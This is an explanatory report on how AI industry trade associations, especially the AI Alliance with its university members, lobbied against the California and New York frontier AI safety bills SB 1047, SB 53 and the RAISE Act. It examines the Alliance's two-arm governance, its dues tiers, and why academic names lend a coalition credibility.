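# How AI trade associations and coalitions with university members lobby against safety legislation

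## Trade associations and the AI safety bills they opposed

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) lobby American lawmakers both directly and through trade associations, which are non-profit organisations that represent the shared interests of an industry's firms. In 2024 and 2025, such associations opposed three state bills on the safety of the most capable AI systems: SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, and the RAISE Act in New York. All three passed their legislatures. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on condition that it later be amended.

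Most of the associations that fought these bills have only companies as members. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023, also includes universities and other research bodies. When the coalition tells lawmakers it opposes a bill, it therefore has academic names attached to it, whether or not those universities have any view on the bill.

### How organised interests lobby

Unlike a company's own lobbyists, a trade association represents many firms. Its board or a committee usually settles on a position that enough members can accept, and the association need not disclose in its letters which members wanted it. A think tank publishes research and policy proposals and has donors, which may include companies, rather than members. The distinction is less clear in practice because think tanks also sign lobbying letters. R Street and TechFreedom, for example, joined five trade associations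 in the letter against the RAISE Act that appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, provided that it neither gives them money nor coordinates its spending with them.

US tax law sets different lobbying rules for trade associations and charities. Trade associations usually hold 501(c)(6) status, the tax category for business leagues, and may lobby without a fixed limit as long as the lobbying serves their members' common business interest. Charities and most private universities hold 501(c)(3) status, which lets donors deduct their gifts from taxable income but bars the organisation from making lobbying a substantial part of its activities. Many charities can replace that vague test with a spending cap, which starts at 20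 per cent of the first $500,000 of their budget and never exceeds $1 million a year. The AI Alliance has both a 501(c)(6) arm and a 501(c)(3) arm.

Lobbying can be direct or grassroots. Direct lobbying means contacting the officials who will decide. For example, ten organisations asked the California Senate Appropriations Committee to reject SB 1047 in a letter of 8 May 2024, published by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). Grassroots lobbying means urging the public to press officials on a bill. The AI Alliance addressed the public with a campaign page headed by an appeal not to let the RAISE Act drive innovators, researchers and businesses out of New York.

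### What the bills regulate

All three bills concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators mostly relied on the computing power and, in two of the bills, the money used in training, both of which a developer can estimate in advance. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numerical parameters that help determine how it turns inputs into outputs, through an enormous number of arithmetic operations. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a law applies, and all three bills set it at 10^26, or a hundred trillion trillion.

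SB 1047's definition of a "computing cluster" covers facilities with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A facility with the minimum capacity would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed. It would take longer in practice, since no cluster sustains its peak speed. In spring 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) judged that only a handful of entities could reach the threshold. Its examples of frontier models were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, which newer models have since overtaken.

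Much of the opposition concerned open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once a developer releases such a model, it cannot recall the copies. People often call these models "open source", a looser term. A 2024 draft of SB 1047, reproduced in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, defined an open-source model as one that is freely available and that others may freely modify and redistribute. The legislature dropped the term from the bill's definitions before the final vote.

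The last term is preemption, which means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Both California bills have a clause that gives way to federal law wherever it preempts them. SB 53 in turn overrides city and county rules, adopted since the start of 2025, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Preemption matters here because many opponents wanted the federal government to act instead of the states. CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, described AI safety as an issue "appropriately being addressed at the federal level".

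### The three bills

California's **Senate Bill No. 1047 (SB 1047)**, introduced by Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by further training a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Before training, developers had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, write a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The bill also required a yearly outside audit of compliance, a yearly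 statement to the Attorney General signed by a senior executive, and a report to the Attorney General within 72 hours of a safety incident. Violations that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, carried penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions.

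The Office of Senator Wiener presented the bill as a "light touch, commonsense measure" that put the largest companies' voluntary commitments into law. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill changed considerably before it passed. The version that SIIA and its co-signatories opposed in May would have required developers to send certifications to a new Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. The final text replaced these with a signed statement to the Attorney General, so objections from spring 2024 do not always apply to the bill that reached the governor.

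**The RAISE Act.** The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) passed the legislature on 12 June 2025. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), its Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, compared a model without safety rules to a car without seatbelts or airbags. The act used the same main threshold, 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute. It added models produced by knowledge distillation, which uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the smaller model cost more than $5 million in compute. The duties fell only on "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The act exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research.

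New York's RAISE Act required a large developer to write a safety and security protocol before deploying a model, publish it with redactions, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a human did it. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Unlike the final SB 1047, the act required no outside audit. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one, but private parties could not sue under the act. These caps are close to what SB 1047 would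 have allowed for a model just above its $100 million threshold, but SB 1047's maximum would have grown with the cost of the model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, the enactment date listed in *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The amendments she negotiated changed some of these provisions.

**SB 53.** After his veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, and Wiener drew on the group's report for a second bill. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists its effective date as 1 January 2026, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer"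 is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. They must follow that framework, summarise their risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any risk assessments for models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers publish only a basic transparency report. Both must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Employees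 who work on such risks gain whistleblower protection. Unlike the other two bills, the law does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Only large frontier developers face penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

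### The associations

Eight national organisations recur in the debates over state AI laws. The table shows whom each represents and which of five documents name it: the May 2024 letter against SB 1047, the list of that bill's opponents in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the joint letter and the AI Alliance's campaign page against the RAISE Act, and the Assembly committee's register of positions on SB 53. A dash means that the name is absent from these documents, though the association may have lobbied in other ways.

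| Association | Whom it represents | SB 1047 | RAISE Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance | Companies, universities and research bodies that favour open AI development | Opposed | Opposed | – |
| TechNet | Technology companies, through their senior executives | Opposed | – | Opposed unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Technology companies, with a centre-left political profile | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
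| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Internet, computer and communications companies | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| NetChoice | Online businesses | – | Opposed | – |
| Business Software Alliance (BSA) | Makers of software for businesses | – | Opposed | Opposed |
| Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) | Software, data and publishing companies | Opposed | Opposed | – |
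| US Chamber of Commerce | Businesses of all kinds, local chambers and industry associations | – | – | – |

The BSA entry for SB 53 is based on the register's listing of a "Business Software Association", which is probably the same group. In Sacramento, "opposed unless amended" is a formal position meaning that the group will drop its opposition if the bill's author makes certain changes. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions after the early September 2025 amendments, so the last column may overstate opposition to the final bill.

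State and regional business groups also did much of the lobbying. A policy advocate at the California Chamber of Commerce, which is separate from the US Chamber, signed the May 2024 letter on behalf of all ten organisations. The ten included groups with little obvious connection to frontier models, such as the Association of National Advertisers and the California Land Title Association. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed both California bills.

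Of the eight associations in the table, only the AI Alliance is known to have a significant number of university members. The other seven recruit companies or, in the US Chamber's case, businesses and business groups. It is harder to rule out any academic members among them, because trade associations need not publish full membership lists and broad business federations sometimes admit universities as large local employers. Even so, readers are unlikely to mistake a letter from TechNet or NetChoice for the view of a university.

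Universities can also take positions without an association. The register for SB 53 lists the University of California and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at its Berkeley campus, as supporters under their own names. The register does not include reasons, but the university had its own interest in the bill. SB 53 calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, and directs the planners to make reasonable efforts to establish it within the University of California.

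## How the AI Alliance is organised and who sets its positions

Since June 2025, the AI Alliance has consisted of two legally separate organisations: a trade association that lobbies and charges dues, and a research charity that members join for free. No university had a seat on the trade association's board when the Alliance announced it, and none appears in later lists of its directors. The governance rules on the Alliance's website do not give members a vote on policy positions, advance notice of them or a way to record disagreement.

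### From one coalition to two organisations

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023. Fortune's article *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023) presented it as a challenge to the dominant AI companies. The Alliance's launch announcement lists 57 participants, including the two founders. Eighteen are universities or parts of universities, among them Cornell, Dartmouth, New York University, Yale, ETH Zurich and the University of Tokyo. Most of the others are technology companies, but the list also includes research institutes, non-profits and two US federal agencies, NASA and the National Science Foundation.

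Sometimes only part of a university joined. Berkeley's entry on the membership list is its College of Computing, Data Science, and Society. The University of California, which later supported SB 53 under its own name, is not listed.

The founders gave the Alliance six objectives, such as building safety benchmarks, developing open models and supporting AI education. The only one about policy was to produce educational material for the public and policymakers on AI's benefits, its risks and "precision regulation". None of the objectives was to oppose bills, but Asher Cohen, president of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote in the announcement that the members would "advocate for policies that nurture a vibrant, open AI ecosystem".

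The first members joined before the Alliance had settled what membership involved. Dartmouth received its invitation after Alexy Khrabrov, an IBM manager who had once done research at the college, contacted George Cybenko, an engineering professor there. In January 2024, Provost David Kotz said the Alliance's early work had focused on formalising the partnership, according to The Dartmouth's *Administrators, professors discuss Dartmouth’s entry into AI Alliance* (2024). The open questions he mentioned included the "rights and responsibilities of every member of the group".

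In February 2024, the AI Alliance set up its first two working groups, one on safety tools and the other on policy advocacy. It asked the advocacy group to publish members' opinions on topics such as hardware access and the regulation of AI applications, and to speak to policymakers on behalf of everyone who relies on open-source AI, who far outnumber the Alliance's members.

The coalition kept growing while it lobbied. It had more than 140 members in over 23 countries when Louisiana State University (LSU) joined in late 2024, according to Business Report's *The elite AI Alliance has a new member*. LSU was invited that autumn, after the Alliance had come out against SB 1047, so unlike the founding members, LSU could have learned from the public record that the Alliance opposed safety bills.

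On 20 June 2025, eight days after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated two non-profits. One, a 501(c)(3) charity, would run research, education and open-source projects. The other, a 501(c)(6) trade association, would handle advocacy, policy, industry standards and some technology development.

The charity's legal name is AI Alliance Community, Inc. Its partner, a trade association, is called the AI Alliance Innovation Association on the AI Alliance's help pages and the AI Alliance Association on its home page. The trade association has also appeared as the AI Open Technology and Advocacy Association and the Open Source AI Association, so anyone searching public records for its lobbying has several names to try.

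The two arms overlap in practice. The AI Alliance's governance summary assigns "policy lobbying" to the Association, but the help pages also list advocacy among the Community's purposes. In August 2026, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page listed the same marketing lead and the same finance and operations lead for both organisations. The Alliance's lead for Europe worked from IBM's research laboratory in Zurich.

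### The two boards

Each arm has a board that decides financial and legal matters and oversees the whole programme. According to the June 2025 announcement, IBM and Meta co-chaired both boards. The other two seats on the Association's board went to Aitomatic, which makes AI systems for industrial companies, and ServiceNow, which sells business software. The other four seats on the Community's board went to the data company BrightQuery and three non-profit or academic bodies: Common Crawl, which archives the web; MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks; and ETH Zurich.

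As announced, then, the Community's board had three companies and three non-profit or academic bodies, while the Association's had four companies. The Alliance said that it expected both boards to grow as its membership did. Later lists of directors show a different development:

| List of directors | Association, 501(c)(6) | Community, 501(c)(3) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, as announced | IBM, Meta, Aitomatic, ServiceNow | IBM, Meta, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, ETH Zurich |
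| April 2026 | IBM, Aitomatic, ServiceNow; Meta's director "to be announced" | IBM, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons; directors from Meta and ETH Zurich "to be announced" |
| June 2026 | IBM, Aitomatic, BrightQuery | IBM, Aitomatic, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons |
| August 2026 | IBM | IBM, Aitomatic, AMI Labs, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons |
| Latest list | No names | Aitomatic, AMI Labs, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons |

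The only university seat on either board may never have been filled. In April 2026, ten months after the split, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still listed ETH Zurich's director as "to be announced". By June, the Alliance's list of directors no longer mentioned ETH Zurich, Meta or ServiceNow. The Alliance gave no reasons on these pages, and websites are often out of date, so a missing name does not prove that a director had left or that a seat was empty.

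Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, appears on both boards in every list up to August 2026. The latest version of the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page omits him and has no names under the heading for the Association's board, so it is unclear who now directs the Association, the Alliance's lobbying arm. Lists from before and after the Alliance's November 2025 advertising campaign against the RAISE Act both give the Association's four board seats to IBM, Meta, Aitomatic and ServiceNow.

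Some directors have academic careers. Yann LeCun, who joined the Community's board in 2026, is a professor at NYU, an Alliance member. But the Alliance lists him as chairman of AMI Labs, the start-up he co-founded after leaving Meta, and as its own chief science advisor. Nothing in his entry suggests that he represents NYU.

### The steering committee

Universities have seats on the programme steering committee, which serves both arms of the AI Alliance. The Alliance said in June 2025 that the committee had representatives of 20 member organisations from industry, government, universities and non-profits. The announcement does not name the organisations or give the number of universities.

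According to the AI Alliance's governance summary, the committee advises on overall strategy, monitors progress and helps to update the Alliance's goals. It may review groups of related projects but must leave daily decisions on each project to that project's leaders. The boards are responsible for money, contracts and legal matters, and two other committees handle operations and fundraising.

The steering committee can still make binding decisions in two cases. A board may delegate to it the power to approve a project, and the committee can hold up the admission of a new member. Alliance staff review each application and make a recommendation, and the committee then has five working days to object, according to the Alliance's *What happens after an application is submitted?* page.

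The committee also shares members with the Association's board. In April 2026, the board's directors from ServiceNow and Aitomatic both sat on the committee, according to their biographies on the AI Alliance's leadership page. A university on the committee could therefore have raised concerns with two of the people who governed the lobbying arm, but that access would not have given it a say in the decision.

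### What the dues buy

Joining the Community costs nothing. The Alliance instead expects members to contribute time, people, computing power or other resources. Joining the Association costs money, on a scale that the AI Alliance still had on its website in January 2026:

| Association member | Annual dues | Seat on the steering committee | "Perspective pieces" a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor member, by invitation | $75,000 | Yes | 4 |
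| Company with 1,000 or more staff, or "major supporter" | $50,000 | No | 2 |
| Company with 100 to 999 staff, or "supporter" | $15,000 | No | 1 |
| Company with up to 99 staff | $1,250 | No | None |

An anchor member pays as much as sixty small companies. Besides the seat, it can lead a working group, comment on research before publication and have a keynote slot at an event. The Alliance last changed the page listing these prices on 23 July 2025, according to its index of help pages, which records changes to other pages as late as March 2026. The same prices were therefore listed throughout the campaign against the RAISE Act.

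The "perspective pieces" are articles that a paying member may write or delegate "to anyone, e.g. academic". A company could use this benefit for something unremarkable, such as letting a research partner publicise joint technical work, but it could also have a professor make a policy argument that readers would trust less under the company's own name. The Alliance's page contains no rule on whether a delegated article must name the company, and no evidence that any member has used the benefit to publish an academic's article about a safety bill.

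By July 2026, the AI Alliance was advertising new membership tiers for the Association, without prices. Platinum members receive a seat on a "policy steering committee". Gold members' benefits include "Vote for policy committee", which could mean electing the committee or voting on its business. Silver members and start-ups receive neither benefit. Non-profits can join at the start-up tier if they are "industry-aligned". The tier descriptions do not mention universities.

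The Association also said that in 2026 and 2027 the dues would pay for a public awareness campaign, explanatory publications, briefings for Congress and federal agencies, and a proposed framework for AI policy. It justified this work by saying that its opponents were "well-organized and well-funded" and that regulation could block open-source models. The companies in the two upper tiers thus have a formal role in setting policy, while free members of the Community do not.

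### From proposal to published position

The governance summary classes policy positions as projects, alongside datasets and software, and gives a position paper on AI policy as one example. It has no separate procedure for them. The steps below show how the project rules would apply if a member wanted the Alliance to oppose a state bill.

A proposed AI Alliance position would probably start in the policy advocacy group. According to the Alliance's *AI Policy Advocacy Working Group* page, the group met every other Thursday and took applications from individuals as well as organisations. The page listed the statement against SB 1047 among the group's publications, along with comments submitted to two federal agencies. Professors could join as individuals, so their participation would not show that their universities agreed with the group's positions.

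The summary distinguishes projects that a member governs from "managed projects", which the Alliance runs itself. A position taken in the Alliance's own name would presumably be a managed project. It would then fall under either the Community or the Association, depending on its nature, goals and funding, and a lobbying letter would belong with the Association.

The board of the relevant arm must approve each new managed project, but it may delegate the decision to the steering committee, an ad hoc committee or certain working groups. The rules therefore appear to let a board delegate approval to the working group that proposed the letter. They require approval only when a project begins or ends, and the summary does not require anyone above the project's leaders to approve the final wording.

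**Drafting.** The project's leaders make its daily decisions. They must disclose who they are, how the project makes decisions and where its funding comes from. For managed projects, decisions must also be "community-driven", a term the summary does not define. The Alliance encourages contributors to share unfinished work and to invite others to take part when feasible, so members could see a draft early. But contributors don't have to do this, and a member that does not follow the project could easily miss the draft.

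The Alliance can issue a finished position in its name alone. In 2025, for instance, it commented on the draft report by the experts Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. Its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* presents the answers simply as "AI Alliance feedback".

These rules do not provide for a vote of the members, so a board or its delegate could commit the Alliance's name without knowing how many members agreed. They also do not require the Alliance to notify members before it takes a position, or give members a way to register dissent or keep their names off related material. The Alliance does have an objection procedure for new members, which the steering committee can use.

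The published rules are only a summary, and the two corporations' bylaws may contain more detail, such as voting rights or notice requirements. The AI Alliance's page on GitHub, a site for sharing software, also refers readers to a repository of governance documents for the Alliance's own projects. The Alliance may also consult its members informally. The published rules did not entitle universities to be told, but that does not establish that they were uninformed.

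The summary also does not establish how the Alliance arrived at its position on SB 1047, because it describes the two-part structure announced in June 2025 and the Alliance had opposed the bill the year before. The advocacy group already existed at that time, but the Alliance had no separately incorporated trade association to sign the statement.

A university could belong to the Alliance without taking part in its policy work or seeing its draft letters. Members must contribute to at least one of six focus areas, according to the AI Alliance's *How are member organizations expected to contribute to the Alliance?* page. One is "AI advocacy and policy", and the others cover education, safety, AI agents, hardware, and open models and datasets. A computer science department could meet the requirement by working only on datasets.

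Universities have to take deliberate steps to join the AI Alliance. It admits members by invitation, after an introductory meeting about what the organisation would contribute and gain, according to its *How does an organization apply for membership* page. Applicants should already have the support of their executives. The *What are the criteria for an organization to be considered for membership?* page includes among the criteria whether a new member would increase the Alliance's ability "to influence and lead". A university that read this page before applying would have known that the Alliance valued the influence its name could add.

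### Whom the "200+ member organizations" include

The Association advertises "200+ member organizations" on its page, above an appeal to join and pay dues. The figure almost certainly covers the whole Alliance, including universities and others that joined the Community for free, but a reader could take it to mean members of the trade association alone.

The strongest evidence is an April 2026 press release in which the AI Alliance (2026) counted "more than 200 collaborating organizations across 29 countries", including academia, research bodies and governments, and said that it operated through both arms. An earlier count also supports this conclusion, because the Alliance already claimed more than 180 organisations on the day it announced the split, when the Association had barely begun to recruit. On its website's enquiry form, the Alliance likewise includes universities, research institutions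 and non-profits, as well as companies, in its total of over 180.

Every member of the Association automatically belongs to the Community as well, according to the August 2026 version of the AI Alliance's leadership page, so the Association's members are only part of the Community's. None of the Alliance's announcements or membership pages gives the number of organisations that pay dues. A policymaker who sees the figure of 200 on the Association's page cannot tell whether well over a hundred organisations pay or only a handful.

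Some universities in the larger group are in New York, where the Alliance fought its most visible campaign. The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* lists NYU, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, LSU and Notre Dame as members, along with the engineering schools of Yale and the University of Pennsylvania. The 2023 launch list had included Yale as a whole university.

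### How other mixed-membership bodies are governed

An all-company board is normal for a trade association. The Alliance is unusual because its trade association shares a name, a staff and a membership count with a research charity that universities join. Other bodies with both corporate and academic members are organised differently.

The closest comparison is the Partnership on AI, a 501(c)(3) charity that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups. Its early funders included IBM and Meta, and it was a founding member of the AI Alliance. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. When it began, its board had six non-profit directors, with backgrounds in civil society, academia and philanthropy, alongside directors from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and one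 seat shared by Google and DeepMind. Under the same rule, the AI Alliance Association's original board would have needed four non-profit directors to match its four companies.

The Partnership's directors approve its overall research strategy but do not decide the conclusions of individual projects, a rule intended to protect work that might hurt the founding companies' profits. Companies make annual charitable contributions, which the Partnership classes as general support so that no donor can pay for a particular programme. By contrast, the AI Alliance Association offers its top-paying members a seat on the policy committee.

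The Partnership on AI's safeguards have limits. Companies still provide part of its money, and equal numbers of directors do not guarantee equal influence. It also reserves the right to reach its own conclusions, so an individual university cannot veto its publications either. But the Partnership's *Public Policy* describes it as "not a trade group or advocacy organization", so a university that joins runs less risk of having its name associated with a campaign against a bill.

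LF AI & Data, which hosts open-source AI projects under the Linux Foundation, has a membership structure closer to the Alliance's. It too offers free membership to academic and non-profit bodies. Unlike the Alliance, it advertises elections to its governing board as a benefit of membership, although that may not apply to free members.

The World Economic Forum's AI Global Alliance publishes the names of its steering committee, whose members advise on the group's work and review what it produces. The Forum's *Our Partners* lists Sadie Creese, a professor at the University of Oxford, among the members, alongside government ministers and executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Outsiders can at least see that she had the opportunity to comment, and can ask her whether she did.

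## What companies and universities gain from a joint coalition

By joining a coalition with universities, companies can share the cost of lobbying, keep their own names off an unpopular position and benefit from the credibility of academic members. Universities get contacts and joint projects with firms that control many of the models, much of the computing power and some of the money that AI research needs. Both sides get these benefits even if they never discuss a particular bill with each other.

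### Why companies lobby through a group

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why groups often fail to pursue an interest that all their members share. If a bill fails, the benefit goes to every company it would have covered, including those that did nothing to stop it. Each company therefore has a reason to let the others pay for the lobbying.

Suppose a hypothetical campaign costs $1 million and reduces a bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points. A company that would lose $30 million under the bill has an expected gain of $3 million (0.1 × $30 million), so it would pay for the whole campaign if necessary. Twenty smaller companies that would each lose $1 million have an expected gain of $100,000 each, or $2 million together. That is more than the campaign costs, but none of them would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to let the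 others pay.

Olson described two ways around the free-rider problem. One member may have so much at stake that it pays for most of the work and tolerates the free riders. Or the organisation can offer benefits that only members receive, such as services or contacts. The AI Alliance's trade association does something of both. Its dues rise steeply with a company's size, and the members that pay the most get committee seats.

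Evidence from federal rulemaking fits Olson's account. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examines companies that gave money to non-profits, which then commented on the same regulations as their donors. This pattern tended to be stronger in industries where a few companies earn most of the revenue, which is where Olson's theory predicts more lobbying. Frontier AI is such an industry, since few developers can afford to train a model above the bills' thresholds.

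Olson also argued that when people join an organisation for its services, it can gain political influence as a by-product. A university that joins the AI Alliance to work on datasets adds to the membership count that the lobbying arm advertises, even if nobody at the university has read the bill.

A trade association's letters need not name the members behind them, so a company can also oppose a safety bill without having to defend that choice to its customers, employees or research partners. Companies have used non-profits in a similar way. Bertrand and colleagues quote a Monsanto executive who wrote that the key to funding groups to argue against a ban on the company's weedkiller would be "keeping Monsanto in the background". IBM and Meta are well known as founders of the AI Alliance, so membership gives them less anonymity than it gives the alliance's other corporate members.

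### What academic names add

Credibility explains why companies would want universities in a coalition better than cost-sharing does, since universities can join the AI Alliance's research charity for free. Lawmakers know that companies have a financial reason to oppose regulation, so they learn little from a company's objection unless an organisation without that motive objects too.

Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a bill would harm research. Suppose also that a company would oppose the bill whether or not it was harmful, while a university would oppose a harmful bill 80 per cent of the time and a harmless one 20 per cent of the time. The company's opposition should leave the lawmaker's estimate at 50 per cent, but the university's should raise it to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80 per cent.

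Now suppose the university's name appears beside the objection because the university belongs to a coalition, whatever it thinks of the bill. The name then provides no information, so the estimate should stay at 50 per cent. A lawmaker who mistakes membership for agreement would raise it to 80 per cent. The companies in the coalition benefit from that mistake even if they did nothing to encourage it.

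Some research suggests that diversity helps lobbying coalitions. Lorenz (2020), as summarised by Bertrand and colleagues, examined legislation introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014 and found that committees were more likely to consider bills backed by coalitions with diverse interests. Lorenz found no such link for a coalition's size or its members' campaign contributions. These results concern support for bills, however, and a coalition that wants to block a bill may gain less from diversity.

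In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) found that coalitions combining different kinds of interests, such as business associations and non-governmental organisations, did better than more uniform ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but worse on issues that attracted little. She measured how far 122 coalitions got the policy they wanted on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

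Junk's explanation is that when many groups are fighting over an issue, policymakers worry more about the political consequences of a decision that lacks broad support, so a diverse coalition reassures them. Outside pressure also gives the coalition's members a stronger reason to overcome their differences. When few groups are fighting over an issue, policymakers care less about broad support, but the coalition's differing members still find it hard to work together.

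By Junk's account, a diverse coalition should do well on the state AI bills because they attracted many lobbyists. But she studied groups that actively lobbied together, and most of the AI Alliance's universities have no public record of lobbying on these bills. The Alliance's published rules also do not require members to vote on a position, which spares it much of the work of reaching agreement. That makes academic names easier to use, but a lawmaker who knows the rules can learn less from them.

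Academic members may also make a coalition more attractive to companies. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a coalition that includes allies of both political parties if they see that mix as a sign of likely success. Companies might see well-known universities as a similar sign, although the paper's argument concerns partisan diversity.

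Before the AI Alliance existed, critics had already said that such coalitions lend companies credibility. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) quotes a complaint from within the Partnership on AI that its association with universities and non-profits "practically ends up serving a legitimating function". The Partnership had a balanced board, but according to the complaint, none of its non-profit members had any power.

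Lending its name to a coalition can also harm a member. Bertrand and colleagues recount how GLAAD, an American gay and lesbian advocacy group, endorsed AT&T's proposed merger with T-Mobile after receiving money from AT&T. After the press reported the endorsement and the funding, GLAAD's president and six board members resigned. GLAAD had taken the position itself, but a university in the AI Alliance could face similar criticism over a statement it neither wrote nor approved.

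### What universities receive

Academic researchers depend on industry partly because it owns what they want to study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies generate and control the data needed to judge their products' effects, and also fund much of the research. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, name computing power and skilled staff as other resources that large companies hold.

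Open-weight models make university researchers less dependent on the companies that develop them. A researcher who has a model's weights can examine its internal workings, retrain it, and later repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. A company that offers a model only through an online service can change or withdraw it before anyone has checked the results. Universities therefore have a research interest in open release, whether or not a company encourages them to support it.

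But a university can use open models without joining the AI Alliance. In Olson's terms, it could benefit from the Alliance's lobbying for openness without contributing anything. Membership adds working groups, joint projects and regular contact with engineers at IBM, Meta and other companies, which can lead to further benefits. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language technology, lists large proprietary datasets, expensive material and greater impact on society among the legitimate reasons for academics to work with industry.

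Some member universities also have direct partnerships with AI companies. The Verge reported that Northeastern's agreement with Anthropic gave 50,000 students, faculty and staff on 13 campuses access to the company's AI model, Claude. Dartmouth announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. OpenAI funded a journalism ethics initiative at NYU in 2023, and Anthropic has funded programmes at Carnegie Mellon. A Carnegie Mellon professor sits on OpenAI's board.

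These agreements show that universities value relationships with AI developers, which gives them a reason to avoid public disputes with the industry. They are poor evidence that companies paid universities to support the AI Alliance. The Verge did not name OpenAI or Anthropic among the Alliance's members, and many of the member universities have no direct partnership with an AI company.

### The academic exemption in the RAISE Act

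The RAISE Act is a useful test of whether universities had their own reasons to oppose a safety bill, because its main duties would not have applied to their research. Under the June 2025 text, published by the New York State Senate, a university that trained a frontier model for a commercial product could not have relied on the research exemption. Even then, the act would have covered the university only if its spending exceeded the threshold for large developers.

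The exemption was already in an earlier print of the bill, and the legislature passed the bill months before the AI Alliance's advertisements began, so the exemption was not a late concession to the advertising. The amended act keeps the exemption and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, also applies it to Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to research institutions in New York.

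The AI Alliance acknowledged the act's exemption for universities on its campaign page but argued that academics would suffer anyway. It said industry had produced most of the advances behind New York's AI economy, often in close collaboration with universities. To avoid the act's costs and legal liability, company laboratories might have to move their research out of the state or "cease research collaborations with New York academic partners". Universities would then lose access to industry research.

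This argument holds only if ending a collaboration would reduce a company's legal exposure, and in most cases it would not. The Alliance itself described the act as applying to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating in New York. A large developer that offered such a model to New Yorkers would have the same duties whether or not it worked with a professor at Cornell or NYU. To avoid those duties, it would also have to withdraw the model from the state. A joint project on datasets or benchmarks would create no new duties unless it also involved a frontier model.

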